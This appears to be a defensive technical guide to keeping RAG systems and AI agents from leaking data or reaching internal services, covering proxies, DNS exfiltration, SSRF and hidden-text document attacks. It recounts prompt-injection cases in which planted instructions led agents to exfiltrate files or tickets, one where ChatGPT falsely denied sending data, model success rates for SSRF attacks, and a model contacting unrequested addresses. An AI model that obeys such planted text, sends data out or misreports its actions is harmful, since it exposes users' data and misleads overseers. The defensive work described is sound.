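A lookup cannot catch domain fronting, in which the unencrypted name belongs to one site on a CDN and the encrypted request is for another. The connection does go to a server that handles the permitted site, so a forward proxy has the same weakness. Docker mentions domain fronting among the security considerations for the network filter in its agent sandboxes. Some CDNs refuse requests with mismatched names, but otherwise the operator has to decrypt the traffic to find the mismatch.

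### What decryption adds and costs

The tool's encrypted connection ends at a decrypting proxy, which reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the website. To do this, the proxy presents its own certificate for the site, signed by a certificate authority that the operator runs. Every program behind the proxy must trust that authority.

| | Forward proxy | Server-name firewall | Decrypting proxy |
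|---|---|---|---|
| Where it finds the host | CONNECT request | TLS handshake | CONNECT request and the decrypted request |
| What chooses the numeric address | The proxy | The program | The proxy |
| Path, query and body | Hidden | Hidden | Readable |
| Setup for the program | Proxy variables | None | Proxy variables and a trusted certificate authority |

A proxy that decrypts HTTPS requests can filter them by path, as in GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, and by method. Codex's proxy can't read the method of an encrypted request, so when Codex allows only GET and similar methods, the proxy blocks all HTTPS requests unless it decrypts them, according to its documentation, *codex-network-proxy*. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* mentions a proxy, still in preview, that offers path and method rules.

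A decrypting proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. With an experimental setting in Claude Code, commands receive a placeholder instead of the real password or key, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to hosts that the user allows. If planted instructions make the agent send the credential to another host, that host receives only the placeholder.

The main drawback is that the proxy handles every password and document in readable form. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the programs that trust it. Gupta recommends logging only a hash (a short fingerprint) of each request body, because a complete log would duplicate every prompt, document and customer record the agent has handled. Programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities will fail until someone adds the proxy's authority to that list.

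Scanning decrypted traffic for secrets catches accidental leaks and crude theft, such as a key sent in its usual format. It is much less reliable when planted instructions tell the model to send data out, because the model can encode or reword the data first. Decryption is therefore most useful for a few hosts where the proxy needs to check the URL path, such as a code-hosting site on which the agent needs only one project.

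Limits on size and rate work without decryption, because any proxy can count bytes and connections. They make it harder to steal an entire corpus, and a sudden jump in traffic can reveal a theft. Gupta gives the example of a tool call that grows from 200 characters to 200 kilobytes. The limits do little to protect a small secret such as a contract price, which fits in a single request. Even a tool limited to one 500-character request a minute can send 30,000 characters an hour.

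### Why each redirect needs a new decision

A redirect is a server's reply that sends the client to another address. Most HTTP libraries can follow redirects automatically, so a check that runs only once, before the first request, covers only the first address. If `library.example` is on the list and redirects to `visitor.example`, which isn't, the HTTP library contacts `visitor.example` without another check. The permitted site may also copy part of the original query into the new address, which passes any private data in that part to the new host.

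A forward proxy catches a redirect to a different host because the new host requires a new CONNECT request. A redirect to another page on the same host stays inside the existing connection, so only a decrypting proxy can apply path rules to it. Without a proxy, the fetching code should turn off automatic redirects and repeat the entire check for each new address, including the check that blocks requests to internal services. It should also stop after a small number of redirects.

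### How name lookups carry data out

Before connecting to a host, a program normally sends the host's name to a resolver, a server that finds the matching numeric address. The resolver forwards the query to the domain's name server, which the domain's owner can run and log. The owner of `visitor.example` can therefore receive any text that a program puts in front of that name, even if the full name doesn't exist and the program never opens a connection. Each dot-separated part of the name can hold up to 63 characters, and the answers can carry data back to the program.

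In 2026, security companies published two cases of hosted code sandboxes that blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups. BeyondTrust (2026) found the problem in the sandbox mode of AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents. AWS advertised this mode as "complete isolation with no external access" but left lookups on because the sandbox needed them to reach Amazon's storage service. In the demonstration, instructions planted in a spreadsheet led the agent to run code that sent out the contents of stored files. The code could read only what the interpreter's permissions allowed, but the default role in AWS's starter toolkit had access to every storage bucket in the account.

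BeyondTrust reported the flaw on September 1, 2025. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but had rolled it back by November 17. In December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the route on April 15.

The other case was in ChatGPT's environment for running code and analyzing data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT showed no warning and, when asked, said it had not sent the data anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence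 that anyone had exploited the problem maliciously.

Both designs depended on the assumption that a program cannot communicate if it cannot open a connection. The simplest fix is to give the sandbox no resolver. This is practical with a forward proxy, which looks up names itself, but the proxy must check each name against the list first. If it looks up the name and then refuses the request, the lookup has already sent the data out. Claude Code's proxy checks the list before looking up ordinary host names.

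A server-name firewall can't work without a resolver, because the program needs a numeric address before it can connect. In AWS's cloud, lookups through the standard resolver bypass the network firewall, so AWS recommends its separate Domain Name System (DNS) Firewall, which can refuse lookups for all unlisted domains. The DNS Firewall doesn't cover lookups sent directly to other resolvers, so the network firewall has to block those.

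### Filters that fail silently

An agent can leak data without an attacker's involvement. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide from November 2026, reports that the AI company Cohere had caught Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trying to upload a test string to an address that nobody had given it. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload. In another project's logs, an agent opened 11 invented addresses, one of which contained a fragment of a working file. Nobody outside Alibaba knows why Qwen models do this, but a network filter stops it regardless of the cause.

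In his guide *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, Mark Bartlett (2026) describes testing ways to cut off a local agent on his own Linux machines. He tried two options of systemd, the Linux service manager, that are supposed to block network access. When he set them in services that ran under an ordinary user's account, the agent still reached the internet. Neither option produced an error, and only one left a line in the log.

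His firewall rule had the opposite problem. It accepted traffic from every user except the agent, which it successfully blocked. But Linux sends the last packets of a closing connection without recording an owner, so the rule also refused those packets for everyone else. All his tests passed, and the rule stayed in place for about six hours before he noticed the refusals in the system log.

Commercial products have settings that can fail just as quietly:

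- Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If someone turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting is on.
- Codex has separate settings for network access and for the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands get unrestricted access if the network is on and the proxy is off, which is the proxy's default.
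- In Microsoft's Foundry, whose outbound controls are in preview, a policy can deny all unlisted hosts and still be in Audit mode, which is for observing calls. The operator has to switch to Enforced mode to block them.
- If several private networks share one AWS firewall, the domain rules cover only the firewall's own network until the operator lists the others.

Reading the configuration would not have revealed Bartlett's failures. After every change, an operator should make one permitted and one forbidden request from inside the agent's environment and confirm that only the permitted one succeeds. The operator may also want to check that other programs on the machine still work.

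### Traffic that never reaches the proxy

The place where a request starts determines whether the operator's proxy can control it.

| Traffic | Does it pass the operator's proxy? | What else can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Loader or code in the isolated network | Yes | Nothing else needed for the host check |
| Separate tool server run by the operator | Only if the operator routes it there | A separate allowlist for that server |
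| Tool run by the model provider | No | The provider's domain list, or removing the tool |
| Image in the user's browser | Usually not | A Content Security Policy |
| Link preview in a messaging app | No, if the app's company fetches it | The app's preview setting |

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a separate program that offers these tools and often makes its own network connections. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. The firewall does not cover MCP servers or the configured setup steps.

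Claude Code's sandbox also leaves out MCP servers and the built-in tool for opening web pages. That tool follows separate permission rules, so an agent can open pages on domains that aren't on the sandbox's list. Anthropic describes alternatives, such as containers, that enclose the entire Claude Code process, including its tools and local MCP servers. Gupta would send every tool server through the same proxy and give each a narrower list than the agent's, since a server that wraps a single service needs to reach only that service.

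An operator's own network controls cannot filter requests that a tool makes from the provider's machines. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes MCP connections that start in the customer's environment, which the customer's firewall can filter, from those that start in OpenAI's service, which it cannot. Web search in Codex also has a setting separate from network access for commands. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages, but a user can switch it to live results while commands still have no network access.

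Blocking one of an agent's paths to the web can leave another open. Atlassian's Rovo, an agent that works across the company's Jira and Confluence products, has a setting that turns off web search for an entire organization. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that the setting removed the search but not the tool for opening search results, which would open any address the model composed. In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo sent tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's site without asking for approval, and the conversation later showed no trace of it.

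An administrator could reasonably have assumed that turning off web search would stop Rovo from contacting the web. The fix is to remove the page-opening tool as well, or to give it its own allowlist. Atlassian's customers could not fix this with their own proxy because Rovo runs on Atlassian's systems. PromptArmor reported the problem on May 23, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed images from addresses in the model's answers. Fixing the page-opening tool would not have stopped these image requests, because the user's browser makes them.

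### An allowlist in the browser

A Content Security Policy (CSP) does for the browser roughly what the proxy does for the operator's network. The web server sends it as a header, a line of settings that accompanies the page. A simple policy might be:

`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.library.example`

Each part names a type of resource and the sources from which the browser may load it. Here, `img-src` permits images from the page's own site and one other host. `default-src` applies to types without their own rule, such as scripts, fonts and the requests that scripts make, and limits them to the page's own site. If a policy has neither rule, the browser loads images from anywhere.

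When the model's answer contains an image, the browser compares the image's address with the policy before sending the request. If the host is not on the list, the user sees a missing image and the host receives nothing. The browser also checks the target of each redirect. It does this checking before it encrypts the request, so it can compare paths as well as hosts, but it ignores the path in an entry after a redirect.

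The `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only` header reports violations but still loads the resources, so developers can test a policy before enforcing it. To block those resources, the server has to send the enforcing header, `Content-Security-Policy`, with every page that displays answers. Phone and desktop apps that don't display answers as web pages need an equivalent check in their own code.

These rules do not apply when a user clicks an ordinary link. The application can instead remove links to unlisted hosts, or show the full address and ask the user to confirm before opening it.

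## How are internal services kept out of reach?

The controls described so far limit which outside hosts a RAG system can contact. A loader or fetch tool can also connect to machines inside the operator's network, where databases, administration pages and other services often accept any connection from within it. Attackers exploit this access through server-side request forgery (SSRF).

MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, part of Mozilla's documentation for web developers, gives the example of an application that fetches an image from any address a user supplies. If the application's server can reach the company intranet, the user can supply an intranet address and read the response.

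An attacker who gets past the firewall this way may not need credentials either. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin, explains that internal services may not require a password, because their owners assume that no outsider can connect. If a service does require one, the server making the request may log in automatically with its own credentials.

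### The metadata service and the Capital One breach

On a cloud server, one internal address is especially valuable to attackers. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the metadata service that every virtual machine on its EC2 platform can contact at 169.254.169.254. Programs can use it to get details of the machine and temporary credentials for whatever AWS resources the machine's owner has authorized, so developers don't have to store permanent passwords in their code. Only software running on the machine can reach the address, but that includes a fetch tool.

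In 2019, an attacker used the cloud metadata service to steal the personal and financial information of more than 100 million customers of Capital One, an American bank. The attacker reached an internal service through a misconfigured firewall and made it request credentials from the metadata address. Those credentials gave access to other resources in the bank's cloud account. Capital One could have stopped the attack at several points. The internal service should not have accepted an outside connection or forwarded the request, and the intrusion detection system should have flagged a request to such an unusual address. *SSRF defense in depth*, a guide by the security vendor UnveilTech, puts the settlement at $190 million.

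In 2019, AWS introduced a second version of the metadata service. This version requires a program to send a PUT request for a secret token, then include the token as a header in every later request. A fetch tool that lets the model choose only the address of a GET request can't send the PUT request or add the header. An agent that runs shell commands can do both, so its machine needs to have credentials with very few permissions, or no metadata service. AWS lets customers require the second version or turn the service off, but it initially left both versions on by default, so operators of older machines should check the setting.

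### What a language model changes

In the Mozilla example, the attacker needs an input that accepts a web address. A RAG system may be vulnerable without one, because the model composes the address and anyone who gets text into the prompt may influence that address. *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026), a draft standard for tool servers, therefore requires servers to treat every value the model supplies as untrusted, even when the request comes from an honest user.

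In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested how often models comply with such attacks. They built TicketOracle, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about concerts. The chatbot's only tool takes a web address, sends a GET request to it and returns the start of the response. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete them. The service accepts connections only from that machine, so an outside attacker can reach it only through the chatbot.

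In four of the five attacks, the attacker typed a request containing an internal address into the chat. The goals were to check whether a port was open, to read user records, to delete something, and to make a change through an address that returned an empty response. In the fifth attack, the instructions were in a concert review, which the chatbot read when another user asked about the event. The researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. The table shows the number of successes.

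| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete something | Change with empty response | Planted review, with an allowlist in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
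| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist in the last column was only an instruction in the system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and required the model to refuse all others. The fetch tool would still open any address. The instruction stopped all four typed attacks on every model. With it, the planted review attack succeeded ten times on Llama, up from six without it, and never on GPT-oss, down from five.

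These results don't show that the list made Llama more obedient to attackers, because the attack changed along with the defense. The review in the second test also contained a false notice that the operator had extended the list. The ten trials also took place in a single conversation, so they were far from independent. Claude's refusals, for example, grew shorter as the conversation went on. A score of ten out of ten may therefore reflect one early decision that the model kept repeating.

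The scores may also understate how often the chatbot sent a forbidden request. Except in the attack with an empty response, a trial counted as a successful attack only if the chatbot also repeated the result to the user. A chatbot that deleted a user without mentioning it would have counted as resisting the attack.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the application has to enforce the restriction in its own code. In their preferred design, the model supplies only an event's identifier, and the application checks it and builds the web address. This suits any tool that reads from one known service. A general loader or fetch tool still has to accept addresses, so it needs a fuller check.

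### Checking where a name leads

A domain allowlist checks names, but the owner of a domain decides which numeric address each name leads to. Nothing prevents the owner of a permitted domain, or someone who has taken over one of its neglected subdomains, from pointing a name at 127.0.0.1, the address by which every machine refers to itself. The check described earlier for host names therefore needs some further steps:

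1. Check the scheme, host and port against the allowlist.
2. Look up the host once, and collect every IPv4 and IPv6 address in the answer.
3. Refuse the request if any of these addresses is not public.
4. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, without looking up the name again.
5. If the server replies with a redirect, return to step 1 with the new address.

IPv4 is the older numbering system for the internet and IPv6 the newer, and many machines use both. A check that covers only IPv4 fails if the fetching program then chooses an IPv6 address from the same answer. The main ranges to refuse are these:

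| Range | IPv4 | IPv6 | What a request could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | `127.0.0.0/8` | `::1` | Other services on the same machine |
| Private | `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` | `fc00::/7` | The organization's internal network |
| Link-local | `169.254.0.0/16` | `fe80::/10` | Directly connected machines, and the metadata service |

The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share, so `127.0.0.0/8` covers every address that begins with 127. The table is not complete. The address `0.0.0.0` often leads to the local machine, and an IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address, which the check has to extract and test. Using a maintained library that recognizes public addresses is safer than listing the forbidden ranges by hand. Some organizations also give internal machines public addresses and protect them with a firewall. No library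 can recognize those addresses as internal, so the operator has to add them to the forbidden ranges.

### How DNS rebinding defeats a double lookup

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because most HTTP libraries take a hostname and look it up themselves. A developer may write a function that looks up the host and approves the request if the address is public, then pass the original URL to the library, which looks up the host again. An attacker who runs the domain's name server can answer the first lookup with a public address and the second with an internal one, an attack called DNS rebinding. The library then connects to an address that the function never checked.

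LangChain's package for OpenAI models, `langchain-openai`, had this flaw in its token-counting function, where few operators would look for network traffic. Developers can use the function to count the tokens in a message before sending it to a model. An image's token count depends on its size, so the function downloaded the image, and an earlier version did so without checking where the address led. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026) lists the first repair, in version 1.1.9, which refused private and metadata addresses, limited downloads to 50 megabytes and five seconds, and let developers turn image fetching off.

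That repair looked up the name once to check it and again to download the image, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41488 Detail* (2026). Version 1.1.14 brought a second repair in April 2026. The package now looks up the name once, checks every address in the answer, connects to an address that passed and does not follow redirects, according to GCVE's *GHSA-r7w7-9xr2-qq2r* (2026).

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) describes the practical impact as limited because the function passed the response straight to an image library. An attacker would have had trouble reading an internal page that way. The internal service would still have received the request, and in TicketOracle a single GET request was enough to delete a user.

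When a program connects to a stored IP address that it has already checked, it is better to change only the step that opens the connection. The library then uses the checked address but still sends the original hostname and compares the website's certificate with it. UnveilTech objects that connecting to a stored address interferes with the encrypted connection, since the certificate is for the hostname. This is true if the program replaces the hostname in the URL with the IP address.

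If the fetch tool connects through a forward proxy, steps 2 to 4 belong in the proxy. The proxy does its own lookup, so even if the tool has already looked up and checked the address, that check doesn't control where the proxy connects.

### A crawler that needed two repairs

LangChain's web crawler, `RecursiveUrlLoader`, did not check for internal addresses at all, according to the official CVE record. Someone who could edit a crawled page only had to add a link to the metadata service or to a machine on the private network, and the loader would fetch it and could place the response in the corpus. The crawler's "starts with" comparison could also let it leave its starting site. The fix of February 11, 2026, addressed both flaws.

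Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) reported a way around it. The loader checked the first address and then let the HTTP library follow redirects automatically, so a public page could redirect it to an internal one. The same assumption, that approving the first address covers all later ones, caused a flaw in LangChain's `split_text_from_url()`, which opens a page and splits its text into documents. According to GCVE, the function returned the response to the application as ordinary documents. In a RAG system, the model could then quote an internal page to an outside user.

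The first versions of the image counter and the crawler did not check for internal addresses. In the later flaws, LangChain did check for them, but the check did not cover the connection the program finally made. An operator should therefore keep a second barrier outside the loader. A firewall rule that stops the loader's machine from connecting to internal ranges would have blocked the internal requests in all these cases. It also covers connections the loader's code never checks, such as those made by an XML parser that opens addresses named in a document. The metadata service needs a rule on the machine itself, because requests to it do not cross the operator's network.

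### How OWASP's advice compares

The *Server-Side Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the web security nonprofit OWASP, divides applications into two cases. The relevant one here is an application that contacts only identified and trusted services. For that case, the cheat sheet begins with an allowlist and adds network controls, as the five steps above do. It also recommends tested libraries for reading numeric addresses, since attackers can write the same address in hexadecimal, octal and other forms.

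The cheat sheet is stricter about redirects and tells developers to turn them off. This is simpler for a loader with a short list of sources, because the operator can enter each page's final address. A fetch tool that opens many public pages would fail too often without redirects, so it has to repeat the check at each one.

The cheat sheet also requires a numeric address to belong to one of the trusted services, whereas step 3 accepts any public address. Few operators could maintain a list of trusted addresses for public websites, which change their addresses without notice, but it is practical for a handful of internal servers.

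OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) warns developers not to rely on a deny list against SSRF because attackers have tools for bypassing them. The table of forbidden ranges is a deny list, so it is acceptable as a second check behind an allowlist but would be a weak defense alone. OWASP also advises against returning raw responses to users, which fits badly with RAG because its purpose is to pass on what it fetched.

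### When the system must read internal sites

Many companies want their assistant to answer from an internal wiki, which has a private address that step 3 would refuse. An exception for the wiki alone is better than switching off the check for private addresses, which is quicker but also opens the databases and administration pages on the same network. Even with this exception, one program can reach both the public web and the internal network, and a mistake in its checks can connect the two.

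*API7:2023 サーバーサイドリクエストフォージェリ (Server Side Request Forgery)*, from the Japanese edition of OWASP's API security guidance, recommends isolating the component that fetches resources, because it normally needs remote resources, not internal ones. A company assistant needs both, so the operator should run two fetchers. The public fetcher has an allowlist of outside domains, refuses all private IP addresses and runs on a network with no route to internal machines. The internal fetcher has no route to the internet. Its allowlist contains exact host names with their expected IP addresses, and it logs in with an account that can read the wiki but not change anything.

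For most internal documents, the second fetcher can be a loader that copies a fixed set of pages every night, so the model never composes an internal address. If employees need live information, such as the status of an order, the tool can accept an order number and build the address itself, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian propose for events. The tool should accept only digits and confirm that the employee may see that order. The internal services should also require a login, so that a mistake in the fetcher does not expose them to everyone who can send the fetcher a request.

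Even when internal and public pages have separate fetchers, the model can read a document through the internal fetcher and put part of it in a URL that it requests through the public one. The software around the model can prevent this by removing the public fetch tool once a confidential passage enters the conversation.

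## What does checking the content type add?

A content type check limits which files reach which parsers, the programs that read files and extract their text. The checks described so far apply to the address of a request, but the loader or fetch tool also has to open the file a permitted server returns. An attacker can use a malicious file to exploit a flaw in the parser.

### Three signs of a file's type

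A server sends the content type label in the Content-Type header, and nothing guarantees that the label is accurate. A careless administrator can mislabel a file, and an attacker who runs the server can choose any label. The extension at the end of an address, such as `.pdf`, is no more reliable, because the server's owner chooses that too.

The third sign is the file signature, a fixed sequence of bytes at the start of files in many formats. A PDF normally begins with `%PDF-` and a ZIP archive with the letters `PK`. An attacker can still put a signature in front of other content, or build one file that is valid in two formats. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are all ZIP archives, so their first bytes don't distinguish them from one another. Plain text has no signature.

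Browsers sometimes guess a file's type from its bytes, which is called content sniffing. Some older browsers treated uploaded text files as HTML and ran the scripts in them, so websites can now send the header `X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff` to tell browsers not to guess. A loader that guesses has the same weakness. Even if the operator permits only plain text, a library that detects XML in a file can pass it to an XML parser. The loader should therefore choose a parser based on the Content-Type header and use the bytes only to check that the header is correct.

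### From response to text

A loader or fetch tool should take each response through these steps:

1. Compare the Content-Type header with a short list of permitted types, and refuse all others before downloading the body. This keeps files away from parsers that the operator never meant to use.
2. Count the bytes as they arrive and stop at a limit, so that a huge file can't fill the memory or disk. The server also states a length in advance, but that is another unverified claim.
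3. Compare the first bytes with the header, and refuse the file if they disagree. This stops an archive labeled as a PDF, for example.
4. Choose the parser from the verified type, and turn off any guessing by the parser. This prevents a later program from treating the file as something else.
5. Limit the size after decompression, the number of files inside and the depth of nesting. This stops decompression bombs, which are small files that expand enormously.
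6. Run the parser in a separate process with a time limit, no network access, no credentials and no files except the document. This contains flaws that the earlier steps miss.

Step 5 matters even for ordinary web pages, because servers often compress them and HTTP libraries unpack them automatically. The usual compression method can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte download could become 10 gigabytes.

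Step 3 will reject some good documents, since legitimate servers also mislabel files. If a useful site labels its PDFs as general binary data, the operator can make an exception for that host and keep the check for all others.

As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* accepted only text and PDF and returned the error `unsupported_content_type` for anything else. The error arrives in a response with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so an application that checks only the status will miss it.

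Another setting, `max_content_tokens`, limits the text that enters the prompt by cutting off long documents. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. Operators who build their own loader also need the limits in steps 2 and 5, because a decompression bomb does its damage before any text reaches the model.

### What can go wrong in each format

The table runs roughly from the formats that are safest for the parser to the most dangerous.

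| Format | Main dangers | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Planted instructions and falsehoods | None of the six steps |
| HTML | Scripts and hidden text | A parser that runs no scripts and removes hidden elements |
| PDF | Parser flaws, and text that differs from the visible page | Isolation, and a comparison with the page |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | The dangers of PDF, plus decompression bombs and unsafe XML | Limits on unpacking, and safe XML settings |
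| SVG and other XML | References to other files, and scripts in SVG | Safe XML settings, isolation, or leaving the type off the list |
| General archives | Nested archives and unsafe file names | Leaving the type off the list |

A loader can usually extract the text of a web page without running its scripts. Some pages need scripts to display their text, and a loader that opens them in a browser runs untrusted code. That browser needs the same isolation as a parser, except that its requests have to go through the outbound proxy.

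SVG is an XML image format that can contain scripts, text and links to outside resources. An operator who permits every image type with `image/*` also permits SVG. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on RAG systems through web content, uses a test system that reads the titles and descriptions inside SVG files. The system has two optional defenses at this stage. One removes hidden or off-screen elements from pages, and the other replaces variant characters with standard ones and strips invisible characters.

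Neither defense addresses altered fonts. A web page can supply its own font, which determines the shape the browser draws for each character code. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues changed these shapes so that a page looked harmless to a reader while its underlying text contained instructions for the model.

General archives can contain other archives, and each level multiplies the final size. File names in an archive can also contain paths that lead outside the destination folder, so a program that doesn't check them may overwrite files elsewhere. Few RAG systems need to accept such archives. If one does, the loader should unpack only one level and run each extracted file through all six steps.

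### Documents that refer to other files

XML lets a document define an entity, an abbreviation that the parser replaces with other text. An external entity takes its text from a file or web address. If the parser allows external entities, whoever wrote the document can make the parser read local files or send requests, including to internal services (SSRF). This is an XML external entity (XXE) attack. Internal entities can also be dangerous, because nesting them can expand a short file into gigabytes of text. Documents for a corpus rarely need to define their own entities, so the safest parser setting is to reject any file that does.

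LangChain's `EverNoteLoader`, which reads notes exported from Evernote, had an XXE flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6984* (2025) explains that the loader called an XML function, `etree.iterparse()`, without turning off external entities. A malicious export file could therefore expose private files on the loader's machine. In a RAG system, those files' contents could enter the corpus as if they were part of a note.

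The fix is in version 0.3.27 of the `langchain-community` package, and OSV (2025) rates the flaw as high severity. NVD's *CVE-2025-6984 Detail* (2025) lists 0.3.63 as the affected version and does not mention a fix. LangChain numbers its packages separately, so an operator should check the version of `langchain-community` itself.

A content type check would not have stopped this attack, because the malicious export is valid XML and correctly labeled. Step 6 would have limited the damage. SentinelOne, a security company, likewise recommends blocking unauthorized outbound connections from the loader and running it under an account that can't read sensitive files.

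The same XML settings should apply to text that the model writes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario in which an attacker gets a model to produce XML that an unsafe parser then reads. They based it on analogy with other attacks and did not test it, but the precaution takes almost no effort.

Docling, a widely used program for converting documents, had a similar flaw in 2026. It can read LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a document can include other files by name. According to the security company Rapid7, Docling did not restrict these files to the document's own folder, so a malicious document could pull credentials or configuration files into the converted text. Version 2.91.0 fixed this. LaTeX files are plain text, so no signature identifies them. A loader that copies plain text unchanged would have added the file names to the corpus without opening the files.

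### Valid files that mislead the model

In the earlier example, an attacker hid instructions in a comment on a supplier's website. The page is ordinary HTML with the correct label, so it passes all six steps. A plain text file containing an instruction passes them too. The steps protect the parser and the machine it runs on, but they don't evaluate the text the model will read.

That text can also differ from what a person sees. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five popular RAG loaders with their toolkit of 19 techniques for DOCX, HTML and PDF files. The techniques either add text that readers can't see or disguise the existing text so that the loader extracts something different. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. That percentage depends on the techniques, formats and loaders they chose, so it isn't the chance that a given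 document will deceive a given company's assistant. They also got the attacks to work on complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

Later studies of PDF and Office files examined why the loaders fail. A PDF viewer draws the shapes in a font, while a text extractor often uses a separate table to turn character codes into letters. The PDF standard does not require the table to match the shapes. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) found 25 ways to make extracted text differ from the visible page, including hidden text, replaced text, a changed reading order and incomplete font information. Each of the 16 PDF programs they tested was vulnerable to between 9 and 22 of these methods.

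Liu and Ming also tested seven commercial AI services through their official APIs. On each service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods worked at least once. The planted text consisted of false claims and wrong answers, so a filter that searches for instructions would have found nothing. When Liu and Ming removed the manipulation but kept the visible text, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

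Office files can mislead a model in even more ways, because they spread text and formatting across many linked XML files. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten programs that extract text from Office files. All ten either included text that a reader would not normally see or left out text that a reader would. Li then tested five attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, ten times each, and counted an attack as successful if the answer adopted the altered reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

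| Change to the document | Assumption that failed | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A number format displays 1,000,000 as $1,000 | The stored value is the one readers see | 70 |
| Hidden text contains a false claim | All the extracted text is visible | 52 |
| A hidden prefix reverses the meaning of a visible word | Neighboring pieces of text belong together | 49 |
| A safety limit appears only in the footer | The main body contains everything important | 46 |
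| Text boxes on a slide have a misleading internal order | The extracted order matches the reading order | 40 |

In a separate test of every attack except the one on slide order, Li gave three current models text extracted from the altered documents and from clean versions. All three models always answered incorrectly with the altered text and correctly with the clean text, so the error came from extraction, not the models' reasoning.

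A better model therefore may not help. The attacks succeeded in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant but only 24% on Claude Code, which often unpacked the files and inspected their parts. The totals in the table come from repeated trials on a few documents, so other documents may give different rates.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Refusing every file with hidden text would block too many harmless ones. Li found speaker notes, which don't appear during a slide show, in 71% of ordinary presentations. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) examined 4,263 Office files and found that 17.5% contained at least one structure that could make the extracted text differ from the visible document. Hidden worksheets and image descriptions have legitimate uses, so their presence alone is weak evidence of an attack.

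It is more informative to compare the extracted text with the page as a reader sees it. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool that does this for PDF and HTML:

1. It searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known planted instructions.
2. It renders the part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear as an image.
3. It reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters.
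4. It reports any suspicious words that are missing from the OCR result.

PhantomLint caught the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers. But Murray had found most of the 113 by searching the web for common phrases, some of which were also on the tool's own list. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the tool can catch instructions with unusual wording. The tool would probably miss a hidden false claim, since it compares only passages that resemble instructions.

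Faster methods inspect a file's structure without rendering it. Li's defense, Prism, applies the display rules of Word and Excel files to work out what a reader would see. It takes about half a millisecond per document and recovered the correct text from 28 further test documents. It can miss text in a tiny font, and slides usually need rendering, which takes about 12 seconds per document. Prism raised five alarms on 193 ordinary files.

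Liu and Ming wrote a PDF scanner that takes less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. It recognizes all 25 of their methods, which is expected because its rules were written for them. It also flagged the fonts in 6.8% of ordinary academic papers, so it is better suited to selecting files for closer inspection than to rejecting them automatically.

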